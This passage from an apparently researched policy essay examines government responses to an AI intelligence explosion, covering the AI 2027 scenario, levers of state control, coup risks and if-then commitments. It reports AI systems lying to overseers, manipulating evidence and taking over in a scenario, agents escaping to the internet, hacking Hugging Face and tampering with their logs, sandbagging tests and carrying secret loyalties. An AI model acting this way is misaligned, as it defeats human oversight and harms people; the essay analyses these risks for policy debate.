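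That is eight months after the first briefing. If each speed-up given in the scenario lasted until the next, OpenBrain made about nine years' worth of algorithmic progress in those months. The officials were among the best-informed people in the world, but they got a formal say in the research only near the end.

The story has two endings, which depend on the committee's first major decision. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and the next model manipulates the evidence the committee sees. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. AI takes over and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

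In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is six to four for slowing down. Outside experts join the project, catch Agent-4 lying and get it shut down. Its replacement is easier to monitor but slower at research, so OpenBrain loses ground to China. To protect the lead, the President uses emergency powers to close the five next-largest American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. He later chooses to defeat China rather than compromise. People survive, but a small committee of executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in history.

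The government takes substantial control in both endings of AI 2027, and the ending would change if two committee members switched their votes. Schubert had predicted that companies would stay in close dialogue with the government to avoid intervention. OpenBrain does this successfully, briefing officials early while advisers sympathetic to the company give them reasons not to act.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it cannot show how real officials would behave. AI Futures wrote its race ending first, as the more plausible one, and recommends neither ending. The scenario also simplifies the government's task by having only one leading company. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later AI Futures scenario, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, which fits the start of 2026 better. Officials would then have to watch three companies, and stopping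 the leader would put another in front within weeks.

### The levers of control

A state has many options between leaving companies alone and owning them. Contracts are the mildest, because they need only ordinary procurement law and a willing company. Superintelligence's *OpenAI partners with US Defense* describes a $200 million contract from June 2025, under which OpenAI would develop prototypes for cybersecurity, data analysis and administration. As a large customer, the government can ask for early access or stricter security. But it needs staff who understand what to ask for, and it loses bargaining power as it comes to depend on the supplier. The blogger Philipp Dubach argues that replacing a company becomes almost impossibly expensive once its products are part of classified systems.

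Security requirements go further, since they affect who may work on a model and where. Companies have a reason to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that a company may be unable, without government help, to stop a well-resourced state from stealing its models. But clearing staff could take too long. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees must get security clearances within two months, and most do, but Dubach gives the actual average as 243 days. If AI were advancing at ten times its normal pace, it would make more than six years of normal progress during that wait. The clearance requirement in *AI 2027* also removes some foreigners from the project, along with people sympathetic to AI safety, whom officials suspect might become whistleblowers.

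The government can also punish a company by refusing to deal with it. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude. This requires few staff, but a company can challenge it. The digest Observatory Agent Phenomenology reports that Anthropic filed two federal complaints and that more than 30 researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it in court.

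The government could use emergency production powers to direct the industry without owning it. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the executive branch force companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets the President control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for that purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could use these powers to claim the computing power needed to train frontier models, which would prevent anyone else from training them. The literal text of the Act appears to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

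Even the takeover in *AI 2027* depends on the consent of the rival companies' leaders. According to the scenario's notes, they do not sue, and they accept token payments because they get positions in the merged project. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that resistance would lead to "a huge political and legal nightmare". An official who needed to act within six days could not wait for the dispute to end.

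Full nationalisation would almost certainly require an act of Congress and compensation for the owners. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Legal ownership of the laboratories would also be of little use to the government if the researchers left, because almost everyone who could run them already works for the companies. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest.

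### What a safer project would require

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Her paper is about how to make such a project less dangerous, and its central recommendation is that the project must be able to stop. The project's leaders should keep testing whether they are on course to control systems smarter than people, and be willing to abandon the race if they are not.

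Governments would first need to hear about problems quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a predefined list. The thresholds for reporting would be lower than those for a pause, to leave time for a decision. For urgent cases, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

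Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve longer pauses. To prevent retaliation, staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative. Federal law already protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger may be hard to prove for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests that Congress also protect people who reasonably believe their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, and state that whistleblower law covers objections raised through the project's internal channels.

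Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts binding authority over the largest decisions. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a model, after its initial training, before using it internally and before giving it wider access to other systems. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. A two-thirds rule would have stopped Agent-4 in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the vote to continue was six to four.

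The other safety features are independent auditing and risk monitoring, a division to plan for crises with other countries, a programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements, and limits on how much AI may speed up the project's own research. The leaders of a single national project could apply the same rules to all its work without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake them. They would still have to worry about China, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of a rival could tempt them to risk catastrophe. She also thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

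Most of this would have to be prepared in advance. Congress would have to pass laws, the project would have to find qualified board members, and researchers would have to develop better tests for extreme capabilities. A President could announce a national project in a day, but without these preparations it would have the power of a centralised programme and few of the safeguards.

### Taking control in order to race

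Schubert's argument supports the claim that an alarmed government will act forcefully. It gives much less support to the claim that the government will act for safety, because that depends on what alarms it. In a pandemic, officials mostly agree that the virus is the danger. But in an intelligence explosion, some may fear losing control of AI, while others may fear that China will get it first, which would give them a reason to speed up AI development.

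The best-known proposals for government control are motivated by fear of China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). Aschenbrenner's reasons are also mainly military, though he worries about catastrophe too. A secure project would help with both problems up to a point, since a stolen model is harder to control. But staying ahead of China conflicts with preventing catastrophe when a model shows signs of being unsafe and the country would lose its lead by pausing.

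In a small real example, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restrictions, but Anthropic would not give up its limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA). His warning supports the prediction that governments will turn to strong powers, but he meant to use those powers to remove a company's restrictions.

The *AI 2027* team wants governments to use their power to slow AI development instead. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on safety. In Axios' *First look* (2026), team member Thomas Larsen says development should take perhaps a decade rather than a year. Such an agreement would require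 at least as much state power as a race, and a rival willing to accept it.

### The forecasts by December 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026. That date has passed, but it is hard to tell whether he was right, because neither the spies nor the company they stole from would have much reason to announce a theft. If China has penetrated every leading laboratory, as has been claimed, leaks are likely, but they may not have included key breakthroughs.

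Aschenbrenner expects a government project in some form "by 27/28", according to a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so his forecast is not yet due. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by 21 May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and democracies had not formed a coalition. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, and it had loosened controls on chip exports. In early December the leading developers were still competing. The government would have to change course sharply for the forecast to come true, though Aschenbrenner always expected the change to be sudden.

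*AI 2027* predicted that the Department of Defense would start expanding its direct contracts with the leading AI company in late 2026. OpenAI got its contract more than a year earlier, and Dubach puts the Pentagon's AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $13.4 billion, up from $1.8 billion. The scenario's timing for emergency powers was also too late, since its officials do not plan to use the DPA until August 2027. It was less accurate about China, predicting that the country's leader would start nationalising AI research in mid-2026. By December there was no public sign that Chinese companies were merging into a single state-led project.

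AI 2027 sets its larger predictions about the US government in 2027, and they depend on how fast AI research is moving. Officials in the scenario find a twofold or threefold speed-up easy to dismiss. Anthropic privately put its own speed-up at just under twofold in August 2026, close to the level that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, reaches shortly before its Agent-2 model. The absence of a government takeover by December 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the scenario. When AI 2027 was published, its writers' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, later than the title suggests.

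## The view that strong state action would do more harm than good

A government could respond to an intelligence explosion quickly and forcefully and still leave its citizens worse off. Some critics of strong intervention think AI will change society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. Others expect officials to write bad rules, or rules that protect the largest companies. Still others fear that emergency powers over AI would let a few people take control of a country. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

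### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for ordinary institutions in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from people and organisations changing how they work. In their view, benefits and risks arise mainly when people use AI, so faster invention does little to make them arrive sooner. They say this holds even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up", which would include an intelligence explosion.

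Their evidence comes partly from history. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but the process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads.

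Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, all of which would help however fast AI advances. They reject nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through policies such as licensing or bans on open-weight models (models anyone can download). They argue that such policies would reduce competition, and that a flaw in one dominant model would affect every product built on it.

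Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models pose a dilemma, because they spread power and help defenders but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. The two would promote openness cautiously and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later replied to critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, saying that their argument also covered AI that improves itself. Many limits on the power of an AI system lie outside it, in laws, organisations and the physical world, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also said that "normal" did not mean predictable, and that policymakers would have to react nimbly to unforeseen effects, such as the psychological harm flattering chatbots have caused some people.

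In May 2026 they responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly but thought its dangers might justify the government in keeping some products off the market. Their response, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, makes a larger concession by accepting that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers. They point out that free tools became far better than unaided people at finding software flaws years ago, and that these tools helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

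The same essay gives three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts activity because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government process, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The United States once treated encryption software as an arms export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

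### Does the argument survive automated research?

The economic evidence from 2026 fits the adoption argument well. Todd found that AI progress beat most forecasts, yet growth and employment barely changed. Software companies are a good test because they adopt AI early. Narayanan observed in September that AI wrote nearly all the code at many of them, but they still needed engineers. They released software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off.

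Automated AI research is a harder case because a company that invents a better training method can use it in its own next training run, without waiting for a hospital or a bank to change anything. AI could therefore reach the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation while most of the economy still used older models, and slow adoption would then falsely reassure officials.

Faster research inside a laboratory matters partly because its results could do harm before anyone sells them. Attackers could steal a model or use a newly released one, and armed forces could adopt it before civilian firms do. *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis. A model can also cause trouble on its own before release. According to *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration in September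 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

Resilience can also be built only so fast, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies would be slow to adopt AI-based defences for the same reasons that they are slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of these systems lack adequate protection, and that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at coordinating such work. They blame decades of accumulated procedures and veto points, but would still rather repair the normal process than bypass it. That may be the better long-term policy, but a government can't make that repair during an intelligence explosion.

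Their objection that nonproliferation delays others by only a few months also assumes that AI advances at roughly its present pace. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones, and then the closed ones start improving ten times as fast while the open ones continue at today's pace. After another four months, the gap would be 40 months of progress at today's pace. Restricting the release of models or preventing their theft would then keep much more capability from others than it does now, and would leave much more power with whoever held the best models.

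Much therefore depends on whether AI can take over the whole research process. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using the central questions of two unpublished papers. They gave AI agents six days, $3,000 to run the models and additional computing credits, and asked them to produce work worthy of a leading conference. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and scored two and one out of six overall.

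The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second system repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

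Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work they were judging. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models than those Kirgis and colleagues used in their main runs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already concluded in May that AI would automate AI research from end to end (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). He has access to better information than most outsiders, but he also has a stake in the answer. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, several outside forecasters brought their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months and wants a pause.

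In his September comments, Narayanan set aside the agents' failures because developers might soon overcome them, but he expects people to remain a bottleneck. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, but they will still have to do the work between the specified tasks. He thinks this bottleneck is essential for keeping control. Fully closed-loop self-improvement could remove it, and he calls that process a more important and tractable target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

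This is a considerable change of emphasis for Narayanan, who had argued that policy should focus on deployment. If a closed loop could take control away from people, the government needs some power over what happens inside a laboratory before anyone releases a product. Narayanan doesn't expect the loop to produce an intelligence explosion, but he and those who do could support the same rule.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right to oppose restrictions, because AI is so unusual that the West cannot safely slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. So even proof that an intelligence explosion had begun would not settle whether the state should restrain AI companies.

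### Poor rules and captured regulators

Other opponents of regulation make no assumption about how fast AI will spread, but doubt that governments will regulate it well. *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, and that governments also suffer from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act. Officials can expect blame for approving a dangerous product, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they keep a useful one off the market.

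On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's "AI czar", called the plan "regulatory capture", economists' term for a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees.

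Sacks had rejected the premise of such laws in September, when he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The same month, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he said that the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that they should be disciplined through product liability instead of an approval regime. A company that believes its own research is too fast to be safe can stop without a new law, but its rivals can carry on.

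Anthropic has responded partly by restricting itself first. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and has delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, and that whether to pursue it must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Neither position fits well with a simple wish to escape control. But Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose on everybody, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the wait to cost the company much.

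Some rules also seem more prone to capture than others. A waiting period binds the company with the strongest new model and gives its competitors time to catch up. Testing requirements and licences are more likely to favour incumbents, who can afford large compliance departments and may help to write the tests. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework on this point. The framework lacked agreed ways to measure self-improvement or loss of control, and would have had CAISI develop them later with the companies it was measuring.

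People who want more regulation have the same worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lorica, who writes the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, also thinks developers shouldn't write their own rules, although regulators will need technical advice from them. He expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts. Private testing firms could fill the gap, but he warns against copying the credit-rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, those agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments.

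Even without regulatory capture, rules can fail because legislators pass the easy parts first. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress might override state AI laws immediately but take several years to build the federal system, leaving nothing in force in the meantime. That would be a serious mistake even in ordinary times, and an intelligence explosion could take place entirely within that gap.

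Few people defend the status quo, even among sceptics of strong state action. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from the policy blog Hyperdimensional, says that the country relies mostly on "faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well. Its author still opposes safety standards for now, doubting that policymakers could design good ones. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, responds to people who would leave the matter to the market by arguing that delay also carries risks.

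Sacks's preferred remedy, liability, does not require officials to predict harm. Companies pay for damage after it happens, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to be careful. Constantin notes that strict product-liability rules, a version of this approach, take effect in Europe on 9 December. One practical problem, Lorica points out, is that a court must separate faults in a model from mistakes by the company that deployed it. Insurers would also have to price risks with almost no historical data. Narayanan and Kapoor see a limit to relying on such incentives in the extreme case. A careless company may eventually go out of business, but that is little consolation if it "might take down civilization with it". Lawsuits also take years, so in a fast explosion liability could work only by making companies fear a judgment.

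### Defining self-improvement

Lorica objects to a ban on recursive self-improvement mainly because nobody has supplied a clear, enforceable definition of it. He distinguishes an AI system that makes a single, bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. Much of today's work falls between the two, such as when an engineer uses a coding agent to speed up a training program or lets an agent run experiments and pick the best results. A law that covered these uses would prohibit methods developers rely on every day, but if it exempted them, a company could legally automate its research one step at a time.

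Narayanan's closed loop looks like a possible boundary, because it depends on whether people still take part rather than on how much AI does. But the law would have to specify how much they must take part. A company could have an employee approve everything the AI proposed, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that constant human approval tends to become a rubber stamp. Anthropic's scale of automation has a similar weakness as a legal standard, because somebody must assign the levels.

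Vague definitions already cause problems under the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the scope of this duty depends on one definition, and uncertainty about it may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. A regulator that relied on such reports to detect an intelligence explosion would lack evidence when it needed it.

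Some measures do not require a definition of self-improvement as a whole. A rule could require a developer to test each new model before using it to build a successor. Lorica considers this more practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria. He also accepts short delays for safety testing. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's own tools. His least controversial option is stronger security for training systems, with a duty to monitor AI agents and report serious incidents.

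These rules are triggered by events an inspector could observe, such as giving a model access to research code. They still have to define a new model and a successor, and a company could blur both definitions by updating its models continuously. So Lorica's objection is strong against a general ban but weaker against narrower controls. He published it four weeks before Amodei's plan, which is closer to a narrow control but would still have to define a "much stronger" model.

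### AI-enabled coups

Even a well-written rule applied by honest officials could create a dangerous power. Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to obey orders and civil servants to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

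They identify three ways in which such systems could help a small group:

- A head of state or company leader could build an AI workforce that is loyal to them personally. Replacing officials and soldiers with it would also remove the people who could object.
- Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Other institutions might then adopt the model without knowing whom it served.
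- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, leaving everyone else without comparable AI to discover or resist the plot.

An intelligence explosion would make exclusive access more likely, since the leading company could pull far ahead in a few months. A model with a secret loyalty could also pass that loyalty to its successors if people relied on it to build and check them. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of the report, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and says a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

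Slow adoption offers some reassurance. After a better AI model appears, an army must still build and test machines and connect them to its chain of command before they can replace soldiers. That would give courts, legislators and officers time to notice. However, cyber attacks and surveillance need less new equipment, and an emergency would give a leader a reason to rush the replacement of soldiers.

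Emergency powers could also produce exclusive access without anyone intending a coup. A government that can stop dangerous training could slow every company but a favoured one just by finding the others' safety measures inadequate. The public might be unable to check that finding if the evidence was classified or commercially secret. The President in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does something similar to protect the country's lead over China, and a corrupt President could give the same reason.

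### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government pressure on AI companies can be selective, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude shows. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a worrying example of government control over what AI companies may offer.

The label was at least partly extraordinary by their own three criteria, because the executive branch imposed it without a new law. It also put pressure on a single company. Rivals that accepted the Pentagon's terms could expect to gain its business, even if nobody in the government had set out to favour them. The dispute therefore supports the fear that officials would use broad powers against a company that disagreed with them. Anthropic would have had much more to lose by refusing if officials could also have stopped it from training models.

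The case is weaker evidence for the larger fear of a coup. The label restricted Anthropic's sales but did not give anyone exclusive control of advanced AI. Anthropic could go to court, and researchers at rival companies took its side. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could remove these kinds of human resistance, but they were still possible in early 2026. Even if a company won in court after a year, though, a favoured rival might have got far ahead by then.

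Rules on the government's own AI could reduce the danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues for bright-line rules on how governments buy, deploy and instruct AI systems. The institute earlier proposed requiring those systems to obey the law, but it now considers this insufficient on its own, because the law will always have gaps that clever AI will be good at finding. The paper's title borrows the US Constitution's phrase for the Senate's role in approving treaties and senior appointments. Requiring approval from outside the executive would restore some of the human cooperation that automation removes, but it would also slow legitimate deployments in an emergency.

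### Power in the hands of companies

A government that did nothing would not keep power dispersed. If research speeds up at one company first, its leaders get the exclusive access feared by Davidson and colleagues, who list company leaders alongside heads of state as likely plotters. Hyperdimensional notes that American law places no specific limits on what a frontier developer may do with AI systems produced by recursive self-improvement. Voters can remove a President and courts can overrule one, but neither has comparable authority over a chief executive who has broken no law.

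This reply is strongest if an explosion happens quickly and in one place. If several companies stay close in capability, or if open-weight models keep up, competition would limit what any company could do, and a state that took charge would be the greater threat. In early December 2026 the leading developers were still competing, so the danger from a single company was still a prediction. The government had already used its power against one of them.

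Narayanan and Kapoor would deal with both dangers by spreading authority among several regulators and keeping capable AI widely available. Someone who takes the coup argument seriously but expects a fast explosion might instead want the government to have narrow powers that apply equally to every developer, with a judge or legislature able to check their use. A government would have trouble limiting itself in this way during an emergency, when its leaders would have more to gain from broad discretion than usual and less time for debate.

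## The view that rules must be written in advance

A government that wants narrow powers with proper checks will find it easier to agree on them before an emergency than during one. Governments also move slowly, which is another reason to write the rules early. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In Congress, committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

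Chan and colleagues expect AI progress during an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking. They conclude that governments should prepare their measures beforehand and bring them into force as the evidence comes in.

This view assumes that people can tell in advance what evidence would justify acting and what to do then. If an explosion took a form nobody had planned for, the rules might not fit it, just as the lessons of SARS did not fit COVID-19. But a government without rules would have to write them within weeks, while the companies it wanted to restrain were changing fastest.

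### Chan and colleagues' three priorities

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to pace and constrain it, and prepare society for its effects.

The first priority is for governments to see what is happening inside the companies, where most of the evidence is. Existing reporting laws either do not properly cover AI used for internal research or do not specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors, and public funding for independent groups that can do the measuring. To estimate whether an explosion is likely, officials would need to know how a company divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. That would give them a much better estimate of r, the returns to research effort, than counting published papers. To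 detect an explosion as it started, they would track the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They would also ask how a company decides to use a model more widely in its own research, who oversees the model, and what has gone wrong.

Governments could go further and have outsiders test models before internal deployment, or place evaluators inside the companies. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and to the federal office that supervises national banks. They would reserve the most demanding requirements for companies whose systems' ability to do AI research is at the frontier or above a set threshold.

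People who doubt that an explosion will happen could support most of this, since the reports might prove them right. The reports would also have given an official in December 2026 better evidence than Google DeepMind's October measurement and its chief's contrary remark in November.

The second priority, pacing, is more contentious. A government could let a company continue only if the company monitored its automated research properly, consulted outsiders, or kept capability growth below a set limit in a given period. Officials could agree with data-centre operators on how to pause particular research jobs while other work carried on. They could also develop tools to check compliance with a future agreement between companies or countries.

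Another measure would require developers to keep some tests and research systems isolated, for example on a network with no internet connection. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why. About 1,200 of its internal AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

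Chan and colleagues treat the direction of AI development as part of pacing. If the market invests too little in safety research or treatments for neglected diseases, governments could offer prizes, tax breaks, computing time or advance promises to buy the results. They also suggest that countries share incident reports, run war games, and make clear beforehand whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research.

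The third priority is adaptation. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI, and would fund medical defences against AI-designed diseases. To protect citizens from the state, they could publish the instructions that govern official AI systems, require those systems to follow the law, and give the public timely access to AI good enough to detect and contest abuses.

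Chan and colleagues present nearly all of these suggestions as things that policymakers "should consider". They name no thresholds or dates, and they rarely specify which agency would act. Their group includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as some of the industry's critics, and it probably could not have agreed on much more. But a government that adopted every suggestion would still have to decide what evidence should trigger each measure.

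### If-then commitments

A conditional rule, or if-then commitment, makes that decision in advance by specifying a measure that takes effect when someone observes a stated capability or risk. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under his proposal, if a model has capability X, its developer must delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. In his main example, X is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then need safeguards that stop users from tricking the model into giving that help and stop thieves from stealing the model.

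Writing rules in advance is appealing partly because it makes political agreement easier. People who disagree about whether AI will ever have a certain ability can still agree on what a company should do if it does. Sceptics have little reason to object to a rule they expect never to apply. Committing to a rule early also gives researchers a reason to develop the tests and safeguards before anyone needs them.

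In a companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky lists abilities that might trigger such commitments, including automating AI research. Companies had already written similar rules for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. The developers typically test their models during training and before and after deployment.

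A law could apply the same idea to an intelligence explosion. With illustrative numbers, it might work like this:

- **Indicator:** the time a developer takes to double its training efficiency, which outside evaluators measure on a fixed set of tasks. The recent figure for the field is about 4.5 months.
- **Threshold:** a doubling in less than 2.25 months, or twice the recent pace.
- **Required action:** within 72 hours the developer stops using its newest model for research. It may start again once the evaluators confirm that its monitoring works, that its research systems are isolated, and that staff can shut them down.

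Under this rule, nobody would have to decide during the crisis whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Legislators would have debated that question beforehand, when a delay would do less harm. The official on duty would only have to read a number and send an order.

### How a threshold can fail

The number could arrive late. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the fourth doubling after full automation is the first to take less than 2.25 months, and it ends about 12.5 months in. If developers reported quarterly and that doubling ended just after a report, the government would learn of it around month 15 or 16. By then, AI would be improving about five times as fast as at the start, and less than two months later it would be improving ten times as fast.

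A lower threshold would help. If the rule applied to any doubling in less than 3.5 months, it would take effect after the second doubling, around month eight. But one good quarter of ordinary research might also trigger it, and a company that had to stop its best work because of a false alarm would lobby hard for a higher threshold. Monthly or continuous reporting would gain time without this drawback.

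Companies could also game the measure. A developer near the threshold might hold back an efficiency gain until the next period, or put its effort into a later stage of training that the tests did not cover. A model could deliberately perform badly on the tests. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions work from MIRI arguing that evaluations are not enough to prove a model safe. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. This is a good reason to require developers to show that their safeguards work before they continue, rather than wait for an evaluator to find a danger.

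Finally, people may change the threshold when it starts to constrain them. Critics of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of conditional rules, have objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. A law is harder to change, but legislators can still do it. In 2011 Congress created automatic spending cuts that would begin if a special committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months, let them begin in March 2013, and loosened the spending limits in several later deals, so the commitment held only in part. In an intelligence explosion the pressure to relax a rule would be greater, especially if a rival country seemed close behind.

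### The dispute over yardsticks

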